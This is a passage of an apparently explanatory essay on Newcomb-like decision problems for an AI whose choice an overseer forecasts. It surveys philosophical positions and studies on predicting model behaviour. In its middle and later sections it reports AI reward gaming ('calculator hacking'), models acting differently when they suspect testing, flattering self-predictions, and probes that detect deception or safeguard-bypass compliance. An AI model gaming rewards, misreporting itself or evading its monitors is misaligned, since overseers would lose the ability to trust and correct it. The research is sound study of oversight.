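Social scientists reached this result in 1954, while asking whether publishing a forecast necessarily makes it wrong. Herbert Simon proved it for election forecasts in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*. Voters may switch to the predicted winner or the predicted loser, but if their response changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true even if published. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached the same conclusion about public predictions in economics and social life more generally in *The Predictability of Social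 Events*.

Their results show that an accurate announcement exists, but not that a forecaster can find it. In the example above, an overseer could find it by trial and error. If it first announces 80% and then keeps announcing the probability it last observed, its announcements move from 80% to 42%, 64.8%, 51.1% and 59.3%, approaching 56.25%. This method fails when the AI reacts more sharply. Suppose that r(q) is 1 up to q = 0.4, then falls in a straight line to 0 at q = 0.6 and stays there. An announcement of 50% would be accurate, but an overseer that starts at 80% and uses the same method next announces 0%, then 100%, and keeps alternating between the two. The overseer has to know how the AI would respond to announcements the overseer has not yet made.

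If the response jumps, there may be no accurate announcement. An AI with no randomness either always or never takes one box after a given announcement, so r(q) is always 0 or 1. If it reacts to the number, its response must jump somewhere. The only announcements that could be accurate are therefore 0% and 100%, and a contrarian AI makes both false by doing the opposite.

Agents that simply do what is best for them can also switch abruptly from one choice to another as the forecast changes. Gallow discusses a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper in which Death waits in whichever city, Aleppo or Damascus, he predicts the traveller will visit. Suppose Death announces a probability q that the traveller will go to Aleppo, and chooses his own destination at random with the same odds. The traveller survives with probability 1 − q in Aleppo and q in Damascus, so a traveller who wants to live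 goes to Damascus if q is above one half and to Aleppo if it is below. At exactly one half, both cities are equally dangerous. An announcement of one half is accurate if the traveller then tosses a fair coin, but no announcement is accurate if the traveller always settles ties in favour of Damascus.

In Newcomb's problem, hearing the forecast does not change the choice of an AI that wants only money. Suppose the overseer announces a probability q that the AI will take one box, then fills the opaque box with probability q, using a lottery independent of the AI's choice. Taking only that box has an expected value of q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so under either EDT or CDT the AI takes both boxes whatever q is. The only accurate forecast is therefore 0%, which leaves the opaque box empty, and the AI earns $1,000.

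### News from the agent's own future

So far, the AI has learned a forecast that the overseer based on earlier evidence. If the choice caused the forecast, reading the card would be more like receiving news from the future. Gallow calls a belief foreknowledge if it is at least partly about the future and was caused by the future events it is about. An oracle who perceives the future as other people perceive the present would have foreknowledge. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do with the oracle's news, even when the news is good.

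One example shows most of the disagreement. A pauper must fight in a battle tomorrow. His chance of survival is 10% without armour and 90% with it, but armour would cost him his life savings. Gallow values survival at 10 and the savings at 1, so surviving is worth 11 without armour and 10 with it, and dying is worth 1 without armour and 0 with it. Before the pauper decides, an oracle tells him that he will survive.

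In the table, b is the pauper's own probability that he will buy the armour.

| How the pauper uses the news | Value of buying | Value of not buying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and goes by the chances | 9 | 2 | Buy |
| Conditions on his act and on survival (EDT) | 10 | 11 | Do not buy |
| Intervenes on his act, then conditions on survival | 10 | 11 | Do not buy |
| Intervenes on both his act and his survival | 10 | 11 | Do not buy |
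| Compares what each act would bring about, given that he will survive | 9 + b | 11 − 9b | Buy if b is above 0.2 |

### Lewis's worry and Price's challenge

Lewis, who helped to develop CDT, set such cases aside in 1981 as more troublesome for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. In a 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Price quotes, he called it "completely unclear what conduct would be rational" for an agent with such information. Lewis wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might break down.

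Commentators disagree about what Lewis's own formula recommends. Gallow takes it to weigh outcomes by their chances given each act, which puts Lewis in the first row of the table. Stern reads it as supporting the argument that the agent's fate is already sealed, which would count against buying.

Price argues that Lewis had no right to stay neutral. He returns to the free bet on a fair coin, where heads pays more but a reliable informant reports that the coin nearly always lands tails when this agent bets. Lewis held that such evidence overrides the chances, so his view favours tails if the agent has to bet.

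Adding the option of not betting reverses CDT's recommendation, even though the bet is free and so nobody would decline it. The informant's report is then about what happens *if* the agent bets. Lewis insisted that CDT should use the probabilities an agent has before it supposes it will perform any particular act, since otherwise CDT would turn into EDT. The only such probabilities here are the 50% chances, which favour heads.

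Lewis could recommend heads in both games, but that conflicts with his view that such evidence overrides the chances. He could recommend tails in both, but that conflicts with his version of CDT. Or he could accept the reversal, which is hard to believe. Price also rejects Lewis's decision to leave these cases out of his theory, because some of them are Newcomb problems, which philosophers devised CDT to handle.

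Price's answer is to decide by the evidence, which seems to give the same figures as EDT in the pauper's case. Given his evidence, the pauper is sure to survive whatever he does, so buying armour would only waste his savings.

### Should the agent hold the news fixed?

Two other philosophers reach the same advice using interventions. Christopher Hitchcock, whose proposal both Stern and Gallow describe, keeps the usual rule that an agent should treat its act as an intervention, but changes when the agent takes account of the news. The pauper first imagines intervening to buy armour or not to buy it, and only then conditions on his survival. Since he survives in both cases, he compares 10 for buying armour with 11 for not buying it, and keeps his savings.

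Stern accepts this advice in simple cases, but shows that the method can count mere evidence as influence. For example, suppose that in the pauper's story there is a 10% chance that the prince will call off the battle, in which case the pauper is sure to survive but loses a day's pay, worth 2 to him. If the battle goes ahead, he dies without armour and survives eight times out of nine with it. His overall chance of survival is still 10% without armour and 90% with it.

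If the pauper doesn't buy armour and yet survives, the prince must have called off the battle. If he buys it and survives, the probability that the prince called off the battle is 0.1 / 0.9, or one in nine. On Hitchcock's method, buying is worth 10 − 2/9, or about 9.8, and not buying is worth 11 − 2 = 9. He should buy the armour because buying it is good news about his pay, although it doesn't influence the prince. The example of the burglar and the fallen door was similar.

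As with the door, Stern's remedy is to treat the news, here the pauper's survival, as an intervention too. The chance that the prince calls off the battle then stays at 10% whatever the pauper does. Buying is worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 and not buying is worth 11 − 0.2 = 10.8, so the pauper keeps his savings.

Stern accepts that, for all the pauper knows, he will survive because he buys armour. But Stern claims that an agent, while deliberating, must treat its choice as irrelevant to anything it already has evidence about, a condition he traces to Frank Ramsey. The drawback is that the pauper no longer decides by conditioning on exactly what he has learned. Stern grants that someone might turn this into a new argument against CDT.

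### Gallow's defence of CDT

Gallow thinks that CDT needs neither change, because the pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. Only the second claim would make armour pointless. Inferring it from the first is the mistake Dummett found in the reasoning of Londoners who stayed out of the shelters.

Gallow's version of CDT puts two conditions on judgements about what an act would bring about. First, if the agent performs the act, then what the act would bring about is what actually happens. Second, anything the choice does not influence stays as it is. The second condition lets CDT use the oracle's news in simple cases. Suppose a bet wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle says that it will land tails. Based on the chances alone, the bet has an expected value of $25. But betting does not influence the coin,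 so the coin would still land tails if the agent bet, and CDT advises against betting.

Armour does influence survival, so the pauper's case is harder. His evidence leaves two possibilities:

1. He buys armour and survives, with probability b. Buying is then worth 10. If he had not bought it, he would have had his ordinary 10% chance, worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.
2. He does not buy armour and survives, with probability 1 − b. Not buying is then worth 11. If he had bought it, he would have had his ordinary 90% chance, worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

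Buying is therefore worth 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b, and not buying is worth 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b. The two are equal when b is 0.2. He should buy if he thinks the probability that he will buy is above 0.2, and should not buy if he thinks it is below 0.2.

Gallow agrees that CDT's advice should not depend on what the agent expects to do. But this is an old fault, which appears whenever a traveller tries to avoid Death or to find a cake that a fairy godmother has left in the city where she predicts he will go. Gallow also thinks that the judgements behind the advice are correct. If a friend buys armour and survives, the armour very probably saved his life. If a friend doesn't buy it and survives, buying it would have wasted his savings.

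The news is evidence about b, so the value of b is not arbitrary. Suppose that before the prophecy the pauper thought he was as likely to buy armour as not, and that the prophecy has not yet influenced his decision. Most survivors wear armour, so his probability of buying it should rise from 50% to 90%. Buying is then worth 9.9 and not buying 2.9. On these assumptions, under Gallow's version of CDT, he should buy unless he was more than 97% sure before the prophecy that he would not.

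There is another reason to doubt the advice not to buy armour. Suppose the oracle tells every pauper the truth, whether the news is good or bad. After bad news, EDT and the methods of Hitchcock and Stern all recommend keeping the savings, since a man who is going to die has no use for armour. Paupers who follow this advice therefore never buy armour, and only 10% of them survive. Their average payoff, counting those who die, is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Paupers who buy armour whatever they hear average 0.9 × 10 = 9. Paupers who never buy do better by 1 when they hear good news, but far fewer of them hear it.

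This comparison resembles the one between AIs that take both boxes when they see a million and AIs that take only one. It shows which rule leads to better results, but someone who has already heard the prophecy may still insist that he is no longer choosing a rule. The other familiar problem arises if a pauper buys armour only after hearing that he will die, and needs the armour to survive. Either prophecy would then be false, because he would live if told he will die and die if told he will live.

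Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, doubt that such cases can show which decision theory is right. In one example they discuss, a newspaper from the future reports that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue at your archaeological dig. Everyone at the dig has two thumbs, and you would rather have the statue than keep both of yours. Nikk Effingham argues that it is rational to cut off a thumb, and that a causal decision theorist should agree, because in time-travel cases finding the statue depends causally on losing the thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal decision theorist can consistently refuse.

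They argue that someone who refuses and misses out on the statue may look absurd without being irrational, like a person who sensibly ignores a superstition, walks under a ladder and immediately falls over. This is a good reply to the taunt that two-boxers are poor. It is less useful to a developer deciding how an AI should respond to such news, who will want to know how much each response earns on average.

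### When the news is about the choice itself

An AI that reads its forecast learns about its choice itself, while the pauper hears only about the result of his, so the AI's news is harder to hold fixed. Gallow imagines an agent that can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle who announces that it will take the $1. The agent should obviously take the $100. If the oracle is right, the agent will take the $1, but that makes the choice foreseeable, not sensible. As the agent starts to reach for the $100, it should begin to doubt the prophecy.

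Stern's method has difficulty here. If the oracle says that the agent will take the $100, we would have to evaluate taking the $1 while holding fixed that the agent takes the $100, which is impossible. We could say that the later supposition cancels the earlier one, so that taking the $1 is worth $1. But if the oracle says only that the agent will be $100 richer in ten minutes, supposing that the agent takes the $1 doesn't cancel that news. Under Stern's method, the agent is then $100 richer whichever amount it takes, so it is permitted to take the $1. Gallow regards this as bad advice even if nobody acts on it.

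If the choice causes the forecast with 99% reliability, the same methods give different recommendations to an AI that reads "one box" on its card. Going by the chances alone, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If the AI instead holds the forecast on the card fixed, the million is in the box, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. EDT and the methods of Hitchcock and Stern hold it fixed, so they recommend both boxes. On Gallow's version of CDT, taking one box is worth $990,000 + $10,000 × b and taking both is worth $1,001,000 − $990,000 × b, where b is the AI's own probability of taking one box after it has read the card. One box is better if b is above 1.1%. An AI that was undecided before it read the card should now put b at 99%, so Gallow's version recommends that it take one box.

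When an overseer forecasts from weights and logs, the AI's choice does not cause the forecast on the card, so the card does not give the AI foreknowledge in Gallow's sense. It is ordinary evidence about a box whose contents the choice cannot influence, so CDT, EDT and the proposals of Hitchcock, Stern and Gallow all recommend taking both boxes, whichever forecast the AI reads. FDT still recommends one box to an AI that reads "one box", provided the overseer was forecasting how the AI's decision rule would respond to that card.

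## How well can AI choices be forecast, and how do agents respond to being forecast?

EDT's advice to an AI in Newcomb's problem depends on the overseer's accuracy, which was assumed in the examples so far. A real overseer's accuracy would depend on what it knows about the AI and how closely the new choice resembles earlier ones.

### What past behaviour reveals

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has a complete record of an AI's behaviour in one environment and wants to predict its behaviour in another. They assume that the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its internal causal model of the world, and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the original environment. The observer cannot see the model, and many models may fit the record equally well but favour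 different decisions once the environment changes.

An AI is *weakly predictable* under a given change if the observer can rule out at least one decision because that decision is worse than some alternative in every model that fits the record. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When the AI has only two options, as in Newcomb's problem, the two definitions are equivalent.

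Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the record, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 always works for these patients, and treatment 0 works for half of them. The AI's developers now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

For the 40% who would have had healthy blood pressure anyway, treatment 1 cures more people, and the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 of all patients. The record has no data on how the other 60% would respond once their blood pressure is healthy. The AI's model might imply that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values,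 so the observer cannot rule out the AI choosing either treatment. With the same cure rates, the observer could predict treatment 1 only if more than two thirds of the patients in the record had healthy blood pressure.

Bellot and colleagues prove that nobody can get a narrower range from the record alone. If the AI learns that something about its patients has changed, and the change could be anything, the observer can rule out nothing, however long the record is.

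An overseer whose logs contain no Newcomb-like choices is in a similar position. The overseer also may not know which decision theory the AI follows, whereas Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI evaluates each decision as an intervention, as CDT does. But their limits apply only to an observer who can see only the AI's behaviour, and an overseer may also be able to inspect the weights or run a copy of the AI.

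### Forecasts from samples and copies

Real models may also be more regular than the theory requires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a language model's answers are consistent enough to be predicted from one another. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For some questions the model had to estimate a probability, and for others it had to make a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at stated odds.

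Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation. They stayed accurate for subject areas and ways of framing a decision that had not been used to fit the method. Weaker models were much harder to predict. An overseer can therefore often use a strong model's answers about a fact to predict how it will act on that fact. However, none of the questions concerned a forecast of the model's own choice.

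Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI came closer to the case of an overseer that runs a copy of the AI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as their forecast of the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

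Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, on the categories where both applied. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst miss was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

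Williams and colleagues trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and real use, especially in the tools available to the model. If the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An overseer that forecasts a choice by running a copy has the same problem, because even an exact copy may choose differently if its inputs differ.

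Accurately forecasting how often an AI makes each choice is also not enough for Newcomb's problem. If an overseer knows only that an AI takes one box 60% of the time, the highest accuracy it can reach on both one-boxing and two-boxing is 50%, which is too low for EDT to recommend taking one box.

A forecast based on test runs fails if the AI acts differently when it believes it is being tested. But Anthropic reported in 2026 that awareness of being tested had so far only modestly affected the behaviour of its model Claude Sonnet 5.

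Small tests can also miss rare behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a smaller evaluation to forecast misaligned actions that appear only at deployment scale. The experiments used synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does when it can respond freely.

### Can an AI forecast itself?

An overseer could try to forecast an AI's choice by asking it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 model set-ups from six laboratories, using nine evaluations of behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. For each evaluation, they measured how well a forecast identified the situations in which the behaviour was more common.

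| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
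| Samples of the model's behaviour in newly written scenarios of the same kind | 0.14 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking the model about itself predicted its choices no better than asking it about AIs in general, and the answers were more flattering. The best forecast came from what other models had done. This method resembles Neal's group forecaster and works only where models behave alike. In one evaluation of whether agents follow company policies, other models' behaviour did not help predict what a model would do. In another evaluation, of harmful actions by agents, samples from the model itself did much better, with a correlation of 0.56.

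Other researchers have found some self-knowledge in models. According to the review in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Critics reply that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model is most similar to itself. If so, an overseer that cannot run a copy of the AI should forecast its choice with the most similar model available.

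Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they had been before training. An overseer has the same problem when announcing a forecast to an AI changes the probability being forecast, though in this study the change came from altering the models' weights.

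### Reading the forecast from inside the model

Slezak proposed forecasting people's choices from brain signals that precede awareness of a decision. Researchers can forecast a language model's behavior in a similar way. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state after it processes a prompt and before it writes anything. The probes can predict when a model will refuse a request, ignore the required format or comply with an attempt to bypass its safeguards. They were less successful when the output was long.

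*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) first forecasts a model's internal activity during its answer, then applies a probe to that forecast. In all four groups of behaviour tested, which included deception and self-harm, the best-performing version of this method predicted better than a probe applied directly to the prompt, though sometimes only slightly.

Neal objected to Slezak that a person has no time to deliberate between the signal and the choice. This objection does not apply in the same way to a language model, which can write pages of reasoning after the probe has read its state. But the probe's forecast is probably least reliable when the model reasons at length.

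Set against the conditions of Newcomb's problem, the studies of forecasting compare as follows:

| Study | Forecast made before the choice? | Hidden from the AI when it acted? | Intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | No, inferred afterwards from other answers | Yes | None |
| Williams and colleagues | No. For GPT-5.4, fixed after release but before the researchers saw the results | Yes | Not on the forecast; they changed which model replied |
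| *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* | Uses only a smaller evaluation | Yes | None on the forecast |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Predictions and behaviour collected separately | Yes, even where the model had made the prediction | Not on the forecast; training changed four of the AIs |
| *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* | Uses only the state before any output | Yes | None |
| *Context–Answer Metamodels* | Uses only the state before any output | Yes | None |

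In none of them did the forecast determine what the AI would earn.

### People who face an AI forecaster

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports experiments in which the payoff did depend on the forecast, but the subjects were 1,305 people, not AIs. They faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box, and read that an AI's prediction had already determined whether the closed box held $3 or nothing. They did not learn the prediction before choosing and were told nothing about the AI's accuracy.

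| | Share taking one box |
|---|---|
| Study 1, AI forecaster | 41.0% |
| Study 1, random wheel | 26.0% |
| Study 2, AI forecaster | 45.0% |
| Study 2, AI forecaster, after a short chat with it | 42.0% |
| Study 2, random device, with or without a drawing to watch | 15.3% |

Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of taking one box by 3.39. In a third study, 303 people imagined situations such as a job interview. They made the equivalent of the one-box choice in 26.7% of cases with an AI forecaster, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no forecast. The effect is therefore not unique to AI forecasters.

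The supposed AI made no real forecast. It did not analyse the participants, so the experimenters in effect chose the predictions themselves. Taking one box cost a dollar, and Naito and Shirado put the average loss of earnings at between 10.7% and 42.9%. The lower figure fits a closed box that is always full, where a dollar is a quarter of the $4 available, and the higher figure fits one that is always empty.

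Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI label moved people from causal towards evidential reasoning. The participants' own estimates fit this poorly. In this game, EDT recommends one box only if

R × 3 > (1 − R) × 4 + R × 1,

which means that R must be above two thirds. People in the AI conditions of the second study put the forecaster's accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so EDT recommends both. Some participants must have had more faith in the AI than the average, but one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Naito and Shirado therefore add a second factor, a tendency to do what one expected oneself to do. The experiments show clearly that people treat a choice differently when they think an AI has predicted it, and much less clearly why.

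In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and learned the forecast and the result after each round. The forecast was always "one box" for half of them and always "both boxes" for the others, whatever they chose. The share of people who took one box stayed steady when the forecast was always "one box" and fell when it was always "both boxes". Still, 30.6% of those in the "both boxes" condition took one box in the last round, twice the share in the random conditions of the second study.

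As a result, the forecasts became more accurate without any change in how the experimenters made them. Overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, still below the 77% that Neal's group forecaster reached with invented figures. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but much of the rise has a simpler explanation. People whose closed box was always empty had good reason to start taking the extra dollar, and would have had it even if nobody had mentioned a forecast. People whose box was always full got $3 each time they took it alone, and saw a forecast that matched their choice.

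### Agents that learn by reward

AIs that learn by trial and error can respond to a forecaster in a way that lowers their payoff. Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse showed this in 2021 for agents that learn a value for each act and come to prefer the act with the higher value. In the environments they studied, the payoff can depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts.

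Suppose a closed box may hold $10, an open box holds $1, and a forecaster reads the agent's policy with accuracy R = 0.9. The forecast depends on how often the agent takes only the closed box, not on its choice in a particular round. Under any given policy, the agent therefore earns $1 more on average in rounds where it takes both boxes than in rounds where it takes only the closed one. It learns to value taking both more highly and does so more often, and the forecaster fills the closed box less often. The agent ends up always taking both boxes and averages $2 a round, whereas it would average $9 if it always took only the closed box.

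The general result is that such agents can settle only on a policy that is still best given the forecast it leads to, which decision theorists call ratifiable. Some never settle. The forecast comes before the act, the agent does not see it, and nobody intervenes on it.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies instead. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents that cannot assign probabilities to all the ways the world might be. Where the agent has no basis for a probability, it considers a set of possibilities and picks the policy with the best worst case.

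They tested it in the game just described. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the forecast is "one box" with probability pR + (1 − p)(1 − R), and the agent's average payoff is

10 × [pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)] + (1 − p).

If the predictor's accuracy is R, always taking one box gives an expected payoff of 10R, and always taking both gives 10(1 − R) + 1, so one box is better when R is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. It also found the best policy in versions of the Death in Damascus problem, including some where the best policy is to choose at random.

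The result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the agent already knew the payoffs and the forecaster's accuracy, so the test does not show that an agent could discover the advantage of one-boxing from experience. Second, the forecaster read the policy after the agent had settled on it. Although the forecast came before the payoff and the agent could not see it, the agent's deliberation was an ordinary earlier cause of the forecast. An agent that applied CDT to the choice of a policy would therefore have taken one box too. Nobody changed the forecast independently of the policy, which would be necessary to find out how the agent chooses when its present thinking can no longer affect the forecast.

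### What language models say and do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues produced the first set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models, and found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT. The current set, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. 407 have correct answers and test whether a model can reason about such problems; random guessing scores 40% on these. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it also found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT.

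These questions involve no forecast of the model's choice, so there is no forecast to hide or intervene on. A model that recommends one box is only giving an opinion about a hypothetical case. Blandfort and Pawar's models predicted their own behaviour poorly, so that opinion is weak evidence of what the model would do with something at stake. One-boxing also doesn't distinguish EDT from FDT, since both recommend it.

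In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was to them. The score has much the same role as the overseer's accuracy, because it suggests how likely the other player is to make the same choice.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models divided:

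- Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.
- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 7 runs out of 10, and then less, down to never at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout, and cooperated slightly more as the score rose.

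Each figure comes from only ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The six models' written reasoning suggests that they were mostly trying to do well for themselves. They seldom mentioned the welfare of both players, and the higher a model's score, the more often it argued that similar players would choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate agent it could not influence, which is the CDT argument.

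The models that used expected value still had to decide what a dissimilar player would do. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability X and otherwise defects, cooperating has an expected value of 3X and defecting has a value of 1, so cooperating is better when X is above one third. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating is better only when 3X > X + 5(1 − X), or X is above about 71%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, the first more often. Two models could therefore use the same decision theory and still respond differently to the same score.

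The experimenters changed what the models read about the correlation but not the correlation itself. No one forecast the choices, and neither player saw the other's choice before making its own. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An overseer that wanted a model to take one box might therefore only need to claim that its forecasts were highly accurate, whether or not they were.

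*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares models by their internal representations instead of by a stated score. Across all 276 pairings of 23 models, pairs with more similar representations cooperated more. This study also involved no forecast, and it did not assign similarity at random, so other things that similar models have in common could explain the result. In one of the games, a player guesses a word from a hint, and models that represent words similarly may do better at this without reasoning about correlated choices.

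*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) sets out experiments to separate such explanations. A model might cooperate with its copy because it cares about the copy, because the two share a goal, or because it takes its own choice as a sign of the copy's. If the experimenters give the copy an opposing goal, a model that cares about a group they both belong to should keep cooperating, while one that cooperates only because they share a goal should stop. Perrault and Wilder ran their experiments on current models in a simulated economy, where each model has to earn credits to pay for its own computing, and concluded that different models cooperate for different reasons. These experiments contain no forecasts either; they vary payoffs and what a model reads about the other player. Perrault and Wilder also found that changing the framing of the task, or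 the role they suggested to a model, could change its behaviour dramatically. An overseer would therefore have to test an AI with nearly the same wording it will see when it chooses.
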